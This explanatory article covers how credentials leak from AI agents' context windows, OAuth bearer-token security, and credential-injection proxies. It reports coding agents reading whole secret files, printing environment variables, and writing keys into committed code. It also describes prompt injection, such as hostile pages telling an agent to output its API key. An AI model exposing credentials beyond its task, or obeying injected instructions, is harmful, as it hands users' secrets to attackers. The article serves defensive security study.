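# Bearer tokens in AI agents' context windows, and the proxies that keep them out

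## How an AI agent calls an authenticated service

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files, query databases and send requests to outside services. Most of those services require a credential, such as an API key, access token, password or private key, to identify the caller. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Programmers have always had to keep such strings out of logs and public code. With agents, a token can also end up in the context window, the text a language model reads when producing its next output. The token may then reappear in the model's answers or in a stored transcript, and an attacker who can add text to the context window may be able to get the model to reveal it. Some developers therefore use a credential-injection proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the real credential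 to a request on its way out.

(Language models also process text in small units that engineers call tokens. Here the word always means a credential.)

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that some of this text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model either answers the user or writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is a shell and the argument is the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model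 replies with a plain message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

Output that enters the prompt tends to stay there. Codex resends the whole conversation, including earlier tool results, with every query. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also accumulates text. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, its context window does not reset between turns, and resuming an old session brings back the earlier files and results. When the window fills up, both harnesses replace older history with a shorter version. This may remove an early string from the context, but the saved transcript can still contain it.

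The five parts involved in a call are the model, the harness, a sandbox, a tool server and the outside service, such as a code host or a payment company. Commands and code that the model writes run in the sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on files and network access. Some tools run in the tool server, a separate program that often follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data sources.

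A credential can sit in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system keeps for a running program and by default copies to every program that one starts. It can also sit in a file, in the header of a request, or in the result of a tool call. Access differs from part to part:

| | Environment variable | File | Request header | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Only if its value enters the context | Only if its text enters the context | Only if its value enters the context | Yes |
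| Harness | Its own | Any that its user account can open | On requests it sends, such as those to the model | Yes |
| Sandbox | Those it inherits or its operator sets | Those within its limits | On requests its programs send | Output of its own commands |
| Tool server | Its own | Any that its user account can open | On requests it sends | Results it produces |
| Outside service | No | No | On requests it receives | Only its own response |

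The model can directly access only the context. But it chooses the commands, so it can normally bring into the context anything the sandbox can read.

Real systems can also span more than one row of the table. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agent service initially kept the harness, sandbox, session log and credentials in a single container.

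### Credentials and the Authorization header

An API key is usually a single string that a service issues to a developer, who copies it into a program's settings. A personal access token looks similar but belongs to a user account. GitHub's tokens "act as your identity", according to its *Authenticating to the REST API*, within the permissions the user selected. Those permissions, called the token's scope, define the actions and resources it allows.

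OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Before OAuth, they often had to share it. The application then had full access, and the only way to revoke that access was to change the password, which also cut off every other application using it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner logs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime, and the printing service presents the token to the photo site.

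Access tokens expire, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token without making the owner log in again. The application sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the service that holds the photos. An agent's OAuth connection can therefore involve two secrets, and the access token, which is sent with ordinary requests, is the shorter-lived one.

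All of these strings are usually sent in one of the headers of a web request, which also has a method (`GET` to read, `POST` to create), a path and sometimes a body. The core HTTP specification reserves the `Authorization` header for credentials. Its value is the name of a scheme followed by the credentials, as in `Authorization: Bearer` and then the token. A server should answer with status 401 if the credentials are missing or invalid, and with 403 if they are valid but insufficient. GitHub may instead return 404, "not found", to a caller whose token lacks the right permission.

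### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to report a broken login page by opening an issue in the GitHub repository `acme/shop`. The developer has put a token, here the fake string `FAKE-TOKEN-12345`, in a `.env` file, and a start-up script loads it into the sandbox as the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. A second variable, `GITHUB_API`, holds the address of GitHub's API.

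The model writes a tool call that asks the shell to run this:

```
curl -X POST "$GITHUB_API/repos/acme/shop/issues" \
  -H "Accept: application/vnd.github+json" \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $GH_TOKEN" \
  -H "X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10" \
  -d '{"title":"Login page returns an error"}'
```

The model has written the name of the variable and has never seen its value. The shell fills in the value before it starts `curl`, a common program for sending web requests. Leaving aside a few headers that `curl` adds by itself, GitHub receives:

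```
POST /repos/acme/shop/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Accept: application/vnd.github+json
Authorization: Bearer FAKE-TOKEN-12345
X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10

{"title":"Login page returns an error"}
```

The format follows GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*. A token with fine-grained permissions needs only write access to issues for this call. GitHub checks it, creates the issue and replies with status 201 and a description of the new issue, which the harness appends to the context. By now the token exists in these places:

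- the `.env` file on disk;
- the environment of the shell and of every program the shell starts, and that of the harness too if the harness loaded the file;
- the command line of `curl`, where other programs on the same machine can often read it until `curl` exits;
- the memory of `curl` and the request itself, which encryption hides from the networks in between;
- GitHub's servers, which decrypt the request and read the header.

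The context window is missing from the list. It holds the text `$GH_TOKEN` and GitHub's reply, and GitHub's sample reply for this call does not repeat the token. (Other calls are less tidy. The sample reply for listing one's issues includes a field named `temp_clone_token`, so a routine read can return something that looks very much like a credential.)

If the model calls `printenv`, which prints every environment variable, the harness adds the output to the context window, including `FAKE-TOKEN-12345`. The token is then sent in each later request to the company that runs the model. It is probably also in a transcript, since Claude Code writes its transcripts to the local disk. Deleting the `.env` file would not remove any of these copies, so the developer would have to revoke the token.

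An agent can run `printenv` for innocent reasons. For example, if GitHub returns a 404 for a repository that clearly exists, it is sensible to check whether the token is set, and printing the whole environment is a lazy way to do that.

An outsider can also give the model the idea through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. The model may follow them as if its user had given them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* uses the example of a repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent then works into its own actions. The agent loop creates this weakness because it gives the model the user's request and the README as parts of one long text. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* points out that language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Codex labels messages with roles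 that indicate how much weight they should carry, but these labels only guide the model and don't block anything. Developers train models to resist injected instructions, with imperfect results. In Anthropic's early single-container design, an attacker only needed to get the model to read its own environment.

Auth0, which sells identity software, points out that a secret can stay out of the context even when it is on the same machine as the agent and the same process can read it. Its example is an assistant that sends push notifications. In the bad version, the developer makes the server key one of the tool's arguments and writes the key into the model's standing instructions so that the model can fill it in. In the corrected version, the model supplies only the device and the message, and the tool's code fetches the key from an environment variable.

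That fix works for an agent whose only tool sends notifications. It is much weaker for an agent with a shell, because a command that shares the environment can print the key. Coding agents nearly always have a shell. A shell command can also read credentials stored in files. Anthropic lists many files that commonly hold them, including `.env`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.aws/credentials` and `.npmrc`, and warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials.

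### Why developers set agents up this way

Before agents existed, developers usually kept tokens in environment variables. This keeps tokens out of the source code, and existing tools are built to read them from environment variables. GitHub's instructions for automated workflows, for example, have `curl` read the token from a variable named `GH_TOKEN`. @IT, a Japanese trade publication, argues that this was reasonable when one developer held one key for one service and knew what it was for. An agent, however, may hold keys to many services and act without a person approving each step, and its behaviour depends on what it reads.

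Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also encourages the habit. It recommends that tool servers that communicate with the harness over standard input and output, as local ones typically do, "retrieve credentials from the environment". The protocol's OAuth procedure is for servers that communicate over HTTP, but even there OAuth is often unavailable because the service behind the tool may not support it. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), this is why many MCP tools ask users for long-term API keys, which usually reach the server through command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file.

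For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), the security company Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model classify each one from its README. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on long-lived static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens), and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% came from environment variables.

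These numbers are approximate. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the sample is closer to 3,600 than 5,200, and it leans towards popular projects. A README describes how its author expects people to install a server, which may differ from what the code supports. The classifier could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. That share, the static share and the OAuth share add up to 88%, so they seem to be fractions of all servers. If so, static credentials make up about 86% of those the classifier could identify. The 79% figure is the least reliable, because the classifier had trouble telling environment variables from configuration files. Astrix also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells a remedy. Still, static credentials outnumber OAuth by about six to one, and only very lopsided errors would reverse that.

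Along with the survey, Astrix released a free program that fetches a server's secret from a vault (a protected store) and starts the server with the secret in an environment variable. This removes the secret from the configuration file, but it remains in the running server's environment. An agent that runs commands under the same user account without a sandbox can often read it.

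## What a bearer token proves and what it does not

When GitHub receives the request to open an issue in `acme/shop`, the token in the header shows only that the sender has a copy of it. This follows from the definition of a bearer token in RFC 6750, which Michael Jones and Dick Hardt wrote in 2012 as a companion to the OAuth framework. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes internet standards.) Anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The RFC's method of sending tokens works for bearer tokens from any source, so most of its security reasoning also applies to API keys.

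Bearer tokens are popular because they are easy to use. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013) notes that the client (OAuth's word for the application making the requests) only has to send the token. It compares the token to the cookies that keep a browser logged in to several sites at once.

### Four threats and their countermeasures

Jones and Hardt list four threats, which they base on a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

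| Threat | What the attacker does | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture or modification | Invents a token, or edits a real one to extend its validity | A signature, or a string too random to guess |
| Disclosure | Reads sensitive information inside a token | Encryption |
| Redirect | Takes a token meant for one service to another | A named audience |
| Replay | Uses a token that someone has already used | Encryption in transit and a limited lifetime |

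Issuers can prevent forgery more reliably than any other threat. Some tokens are random strings that point to a record in the issuer's database, and an attacker can forge one only by guessing. Hardt's OAuth framework requires the probability of a correct guess to be at most 2^-128, about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38, and recommends at most 2^-160. Other tokens are self-contained. They list the user, the permissions and the expiry time, and the issuer signs the list, so changing the expiry time invalidates the signature. Neither design protects against copying, because an exact copy passes every check that the original passes.

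"Disclosure" here refers only to the information inside a self-contained token. The issuer can encrypt that information if the client should not read it, but anyone who holds the bearer token can still use it.

A token's audience is the service or services the issuer intended it for. Suppose a company's authorization server issues tokens for its mail service and its storage service. An attacker who breaks into the mail service can collect the tokens that arrive there and try them on the storage service, which should refuse any token that names only the mail service as its audience. An audience limit does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at the service it was issued for, such as a GitHub token at GitHub.

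Replay is hard to spot because the rightful client also sends the same token again and again, and a thief's request looks the same as the owner's. Jones and Hardt therefore try to prevent capture. They require TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, for every request that carries a token. The client must also check the server's certificate, because otherwise an attacker who tampers with domain-name lookups could pose as the service and collect the token. TLS protection ends where the traffic is decrypted, so if a load balancer decrypts it before passing it on, the operator has to protect the token for the rest of the way.

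To limit the damage from leaked tokens, the standard requires issuers to give each token a limited lifetime. Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less, particularly for clients that run in a browser or anywhere else leaks are likely. They also recommend restricting each token to a specific scope.

### Tokens in URLs

A client can send a bearer token in the `Authorization` header, in the body of a form, or in the URL itself, as in `/resource?access_token=FAKE-TOKEN-12345`. TLS encrypts the URL on the network, but browsers keep a history of URLs and web servers log them, often with little protection. A token in a URL can therefore end up in several files without an attack. Jones and Hardt included this method only because developers were already using it, and they advise against it unless the other two are impossible.

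Browsers can also pass a URL to another website in the `Referer` header, which names the page a visitor came from. The `Authorization` header is safer for tokens because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, web servers and proxies give it special treatment that they don't give to an arbitrary part of a URL. A token in a context window also lacks this protection, since a harness normally saves and resends whatever text is there.

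### What the token leaves out

An issuer can limit a bearer token's audience, scope and lifetime. It can also limit the number of uses, although few issuers do. But a bearer token cannot prove who is calling, and it is not tied to a particular request or to what the user wanted done.

Hardt states that the OAuth framework gives a service no way to check that the client presenting a token is the one that received it from the issuer. Someone who copies the developer's GitHub token can use it from another country while the developer's laptop is switched off, and GitHub will treat the requests as the developer's. The service may detect an unfamiliar network address, but that check is separate from validating the token. A key-bound token closes this gap by requiring the caller to prove that it holds a particular private key, so such a token is no longer a bearer token.

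A bearer token is also not tied to a particular request. An attacker can copy the header from the request that opened the login issue and attach it to one that rewrites every other issue in the repository. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe signed requests as an optional defence. The client uses a secret to compute a signature over the request, so changing the request invalidates the signature. If every request also includes a unique identifier, the service can refuse a second copy.

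A bearer credential can be limited to a single use. After a user approves an application in OAuth, the application receives an authorization code, which it exchanges for an access token. Hardt describes these codes as bearer credentials but requires them to be short-lived and single-use. If someone presents a code twice, the authorization server should try to revoke the access tokens it has already issued for that code. Issuers may limit the uses of access tokens in a similar way, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls would then have to keep fetching new ones. Without a limit, a thief can keep using a stolen token until it expires or the owner revokes it. The owner's requests still work in the meantime, so no failed request alerts them to the theft.

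The user's purpose is the hardest thing to put into a token. The developer in the example wanted one report about a broken login page, and the narrowest suitable GitHub permission was write access to issues. That permission also lets an agent post spam, overwrite other people's reports, and copy private code into an issue that outsiders can read. GitHub can check whether the token allows an action, but it has no record of what the developer asked for. Signing the request would not help, because an agent that has misunderstood its task or followed someone else's instructions can still sign the wrong request.

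### Why some tokens are hard to revoke

How quickly an owner can cancel a stolen token depends on how the service checks it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013) defines a standard way to request that the issuer invalidate a token. If the token refers to a database record, the service looks up that record when the token arrives. Once the issuer marks the record as revoked, the next lookup fails.

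When the service and the issuer run on separate systems, the service can check a token by querying the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this query, in which the service sends the token and asks whether it is active. An active token is usually one that the issuer created, that has neither expired nor been revoked, and that is valid at the service asking. Services sometimes store the answer for a while to avoid repeating the query, and a revoked token can keep working during that time.

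A self-contained token avoids the query. The service checks the signature and expiry time itself, which is faster and suits companies with many separate services. But revoking a token does not change it, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. The issuer could distribute a list of revoked tokens, but every service would then have to check it, which brings back much of the work the design was meant to avoid.

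Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a compromise they call passive revocation. The issuer keeps access tokens short-lived and revokes the refresh token when something goes wrong. The client then can't get new access tokens, but the current one works until it expires. If the owner revokes access ten minutes after a one-hour token is issued, a thief may still be able to use that token for another fifty minutes.

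The company that issues a static API key usually checks it too, so it can revoke the key almost immediately. But many keys have no expiry date, and a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so the key keeps working until the owner notices something wrong and revokes it.

### The client that has to keep the secret

Jones and Hardt require clients to keep bearer tokens from leaking to unintended parties. They call this the primary security consideration and say it underlies all their more specific recommendations. TLS protects the token on its way to the service, and secure storage protects it on disk. Under the standard, the client is responsible for handling it properly in between.

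Hardt's OAuth framework classifies clients by whether they can keep their credentials secret. An application on a well-guarded web server is a confidential client, while browser code and programs installed on a user's device are public clients. Anyone can extract a password built into an installed program, but Hardt judged that tokens issued while the program is running could get an acceptable level of protection, at least from hostile servers that the program might contact. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise keeping access tokens in temporary memory that only the client application can read. They limit their analysis to clients whose developers know the addresses of the services in advance.

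These assumptions suit the printing service that fetches someone's photos. A stranger may have made one of the photos, but the program treats it as an image. Unless the program has a bug, nothing in the photo can make the program send its token somewhere else.

An agent with a token in its context window is a different sort of client, because the model reads the token and a stranger's README as one text. A hostile server's reply can therefore influence what the client does with the token, the one danger that Hardt expected even an installed program to withstand. Copies of the context window also go to the model's provider and often to disk, so it is not temporary memory that only the client can read. The addresses are not fixed in advance either. In the GitHub example, the address was another variable, and an agent with a shell can send a request to any server that its sandbox allows.

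The assumption holds better when the token stays out of the context window and is held in a separate tool server whose memory and files the model's commands cannot reach. OAuth can accommodate this arrangement. Hardt notes that one client may consist of several components with different levels of security, such as a confidential part on a server and a public part in a browser.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also suggest that an application could keep its refresh tokens on a trusted backend server instead of the user's device, though it would then need a reliable way to authenticate itself to that server. A credential-injection proxy does something similar for an agent and raises the same problem of identification. On malicious or compromised software on the user's own device, they write, "No solution is offered here, because none is known". An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's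 README behaves much like compromised software, even though nobody has changed its code.

### What changed in 2025

The IETF revised its advice in January 2025 with RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which adds to the earlier standards without replacing them. It relies less on tokens staying secret. Its list of attackers includes people who have already obtained an access token, for example by breaking into a service or setting up a counterfeit one. It therefore recommends that issuers and services use key-bound tokens, so that a copied token is not enough on its own.

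The new document makes several older recommendations stricter. RFC 6750 already advised issuers to name an audience, but services must now check the audience on every request and refuse tokens meant for another service. They must also check the permitted action and resource. Clients may no longer put access tokens in URL queries, though Lodderstedt and colleagues observe that websites often still do. Services must treat the tokens they receive as secrets and may not store them in plain text.

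Refresh tokens for public clients must now either be bound to a key or change with every use. If a thief and the rightful client both use the same changing token, one of them will eventually present a token that has already been replaced. The authorization server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the current token and the user has to approve the application again.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also considered having the authorization server tell clients where they could safely send their tokens. They advised against it because research had found that many clients skip security checks or get them wrong, and they preferred to put as much of the security logic as possible on the servers. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a client that can be influenced by the web pages it reads. But none of the five kinds of attacker in RFC 9700 steers the client with text. The closest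 case is corrupted client software, where Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that key binding fails if the attacker gets both the token and the key. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025), would extend the advice to threats discovered since.

RFC 9700 recommends key binding and audience limits but does not require them, and it notes that architecture or performance may rule them out. A service can therefore follow the OAuth standards and still issue plain bearer tokens. The recommendations also cover only OAuth, while most of the MCP servers in Astrix's survey relied on static credentials. A developer who connects an agent to a service without OAuth usually has to use whatever kind of key the service offers.

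## How tokens leak through logs, errors, files and generated text

An agent can leak a token during ordinary work, without any attacker. For example, a script might print the token, the model might open a settings file that contains it, or a developer might approve a command with the token typed into it. The token can then be saved in a transcript, a code repository or another place that stores text, and the owner may not find out until someone uses the copy.

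### Output that reaches the context window

Programmers often add print statements to a script to check what it is doing. In a terminal, usually only the programmer sees the output. When an agent runs the script, the output enters the context window, so a forgotten print statement can expose a token there.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example. A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with scripts, that developers install to help an agent do a particular task. A script in the `google-workspace` skill, which connects agents to Google's office applications, printed both the access token and the refresh token from an OAuth login. Leaking the refresh token is more serious because it usually outlives the access token. Once the harness had captured the output, anyone who could query the agent could ask it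 to show the tokens.

Error messages can also leak tokens. Some HTTP libraries attach the failed request to the error they raise, so a script that prints the whole error also prints the `Authorization` header. In the GitHub example, a 404 reply could therefore bring the token into the context even though the reply itself didn't contain it. Some servers also echo request headers in their error pages, particularly in debugging mode. Rerunning a failed call with more detailed output, a common way to investigate it, makes this kind of leak more likely.

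Models also read credentials from files. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a GitLab access token in an environment file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, sending its contents each time to an outside AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project without the file, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables instead, exposing more passwords. In one session, it wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

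The task required one token, and even that one didn't need to enter the context, because a command could have referred to it by name, like `$GH_TOKEN` in the GitHub example. Printing the file is simpler, but it puts every line into the context. Searching for the one relevant line would have kept the other credentials out but still exposed the GitLab token. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells monitoring, so it is weak evidence of how often agents expose credentials this way. The project's instructions directed the assistant to the same file in every session, so the leak could repeat.

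Ten sessions probably involved many more than ten transmissions, because harnesses such as Codex resend earlier tool results with every query. The model's provider and any intermediary that handles the traffic may log what they receive, and the developer usually cannot inspect or delete those logs.

Some tools also upload files that the model never requested. According to Sonar, which sells code-scanning software, a security researcher found that xAI's coding agent Grok Build was uploading developers' entire Git repositories to a cloud storage bucket. The researcher had planted a fake API key and database password in a `.env` file, and both appeared unredacted in the traffic.

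### How often agent skills leak credentials

Chen and colleagues measured how common such leaks are in skills. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace that listed 170,226 active and historical skills on 12 February 2026, and examined a random sample of 17,022 in four phases:

1. **Collection.** They gathered 37,409 source code files and a written description for each of the 17,022 skills.
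2. **Static filtering.** A keyword search for key prefixes and words such as "token" flagged 8,679 skills. A second pass looked for code that passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. In the descriptions, it looked for credentials mentioned near verbs such as "send" or "log", and for signs of prompt injection or social engineering. This left 3,156 skills.
3. **Dynamic testing.** They ran each remaining skill with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and recorded its network traffic, file writes and printed output. Each skill had three runs on its normal task and three in which the content it processed contained a hostile instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. A skill advanced if signs of a leak appeared in at least two normal runs or one hostile run, and 1,427 did.
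4. **Manual classification.** Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They judged that 907 were using credentials legitimately and confirmed leaks in 520, of which 437 were negligent and 83 malicious.

The 520 skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues. The malicious skills account for 337 of these. The other 1,371 came from negligence:

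| Pattern | Where the credential appears | Issues | Share of the 1,371 | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Debug output, logs, API responses | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, URL parameters | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Temporary files, shell history, caches | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

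Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of negligent issues to debug logging, equivalent to 59% of all 1,708 issues. The category also includes credentials in API responses, so debug statements alone probably account for somewhat less. Still, 352 of the 437 negligent skills had at least one issue in this category, far more than had a hardcoded key.

The rarer patterns can be serious too. One skill for packaging Mac applications wrote a private signing key to a shared temporary directory, where other programs on the machine could copy it before the skill deleted it. Anyone who obtained the key could have signed software in the developer's name.

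Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 qualified only because a hostile instruction drew the credential out; they leaked in at most one of their three normal runs. Another 181 leaked only in normal runs, and 19 qualified both ways. Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which seems inconsistent with these numbers, since only 283 leaked in two or more normal runs even with the malicious skills included. The better figure for negligent skills that leak consistently without an attacker is 200, or about 1.2% of the sample.

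The study probably also missed some leaks. Its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a credential from one variable to another. Each test run lasted at most two minutes, too short to reach every part of a complicated skill. All the skills came from one marketplace, so rates may differ elsewhere.

### Tokens in generated code

A model that has seen a token can write it into a file. Knostic, a security company, reports that Claude Code put the Gemini API key of Knostic's chief executive into a test file and uploaded the file to a branch of the project. A key in test code makes the test pass, so nothing prompts the developer to look for it.

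Of the hardcoded credentials that Chen and colleagues found, 72% came with commit messages (notes attached to saved changes in a project) that mentioned an AI assistant or showed other signs of one. They suggest that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials. But they don't report how many skills without hardcoded credentials show the same signs, so the figure may simply reflect how common AI assistance is among people who write skills.

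In *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were keys for AI services, an increase of 81%. GitGuardian also found a leak rate of 3.2% in commits that Claude Code helped to write, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

The overall increase is less alarming given that public commits grew by 43% in the same year, which means the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The gap between 3.2% and 1.5% is harder to dismiss, but it does not come from a controlled comparison. Commits written with an agent may contain more code, and more of them may come from new projects or inexperienced developers. GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap simply on the tool, because developers still control what they publish.

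Secrets also leak through configuration files. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. Developers often start from a sample configuration and tend to paste in an API key if the sample has a space for one.

### Saved approvals and notes

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves an approval rule in the project folder, in a file named `.claude/settings.local.json`. Some rules describe a pattern of commands, and others record one command exactly. If the model had written the token itself into a `curl` command instead of `$GH_TOKEN`, the saved rule could look like this:

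```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(curl -H \"Authorization: Bearer FAKE-TOKEN-12345\" \"$GITHUB_API/repos/acme/shop/issues\")"
    ]
  }
}
```

When Claude Code creates this file, it adds the file's name to the developer's personal ignore list for Git, the program that records a project's history. The security company Apiiro explains in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* that this list stays on one machine. It does not protect a copy of the project on another computer or a file that someone has already committed.

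Apiiro searched public GitHub in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) together held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro's headline total of 2,539 also includes secrets from older versions of the file, from a settings file that teams share on purpose, and from saved agent transcripts.

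According to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, Apiiro counted a secret only if it either matched a known provider's key format or was a password beside a public host address, and if an AI reviewer also accepted it. Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key did.

A few days later, GitGuardian published a count of 31,088 secrets from the same settings file, about twelve times as many. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) explains that GitGuardian counted everything developers had uploaded to GitHub since January 2025, whether or not it was still there. Of those credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them, which is the strongest evidence of real exposure. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and GitGuardian does not know why. Both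 companies sell products that address the problem, and their totals depend heavily on the period covered and on what each company counts as a secret.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it. Evidence from two security companies suggests otherwise. In all of the roughly 3,000 cases GitGuardian checked, the secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt produces. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, the commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author. Cherny also said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks, including basic secret scanning.

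The file can also leak without Git. In April 2026 the security company Lakera looked for it in packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the file, and 33 of the files held live credentials. The developers of those packages had published their whole project folder, including hidden files.

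Secrets also collect in notes. Some harnesses let the model save notes to a memory file and load them in later sessions. Apiiro found secrets in such files and in handoff and deployment notes. A token in a memory file can return to the context long after the session that exposed it. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read at the start of each session, have the same problem. Radware's *The New .env* found keys in these files, and in more than eight out of ten cases a person had typed the key in.

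### Why deleting a copy does not undo the leak

A developer who finds a token in a public repository often deletes it and commits the change. Git keeps the earlier version, so anyone can still read the token in the project's history. The developer can also rewrite the history, but a public archive of GitHub activity logs even the commits that developers try to remove this way. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes how the researcher Sharon Brizinov used the archive to scan every such rewrite since 2020. Brizinov earned $25,000 from the recovered secrets through bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws.

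Other people may also have copies of a leaked credential. A fork is a separate copy of a repository under someone else's account, and deletions in the original do not carry over to it. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the removed credentials survived in more than 50 independent forks. GitGuardian also found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single public software image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Cleaning up repositories and images does not remove credentials from the transcripts on developers' machines or the logs of model providers.

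Revoking the token disables every copy, including those nobody knows about, although a self-contained token may keep working until it expires. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every credential the settings file has ever held before they clean up the file.

Many developers don't revoke or replace a key after it leaks. In November 2025 the security company Flare found exposed keys in 10,456 images on Docker Hub, a public image library. Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets* reports that about a quarter of developers removed the secret from their image within two days, but 75% did not revoke or replace the key. Replacing a key is more work than deleting a line, because the developer has to update every program that uses the key, and any program they miss will stop working. According to GitGuardian, 64% of the secrets that leaked in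 2022 are still valid.

### Redaction and secret scanning

A secret scanner searches files, commits or packages for credentials and reports any it finds. A redactor searches text before it enters a log or context window and replaces each match with a marker such as `[REDACTED]`. Both depend on recognising secrets.

Leaked keys are easiest to find when the provider gives them a distinctive format. One type of GitHub token starts with `ghp_` and continues with 36 letters and digits, and many AWS key identifiers start with `AKIA`. A regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, can find such strings with few false alarms. Some scanners then try the key on the service to see whether it works.

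For strings without a known format, scanners often estimate how random the characters are. A common measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string's characters that are the i-th distinct character, and H is in bits per character. A random 40-character key usually scores above 4, while the invented password `bluebird7` scores about 2.9. Even random short passwords score low, because a string of n characters cannot score more than log₂ n. A threshold of 3.5 bits therefore misses every password shorter than 12 characters. A lower threshold would catch more passwords but also flag many ordinary words and file names.

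Commands often contain such passwords. Apiiro's examples include whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`, which supply passwords to PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. To a scanner, the password is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". A scanner can miss a bearer token in a `curl` header for the same reason if the token has no recognisable prefix.

Apiiro tried two popular scanners on the 1,122 settings files with secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while both missed 215. The scanners overlapped on only 300 files, so running them together helps considerably. The real miss rate may be higher, because these are counts of files, and a scanner that found one secret in a file may have overlooked others. Apiiro's own search would also have missed any secret that had neither a known format nor a host address beside it.

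GitGuardian estimates that a team would miss 46% of critical secrets if it set priorities only by testing whether each secret works. It attributes about half of all incidents to generic secrets, which have no provider-specific format, so a scanner often cannot tell which service to test them on.

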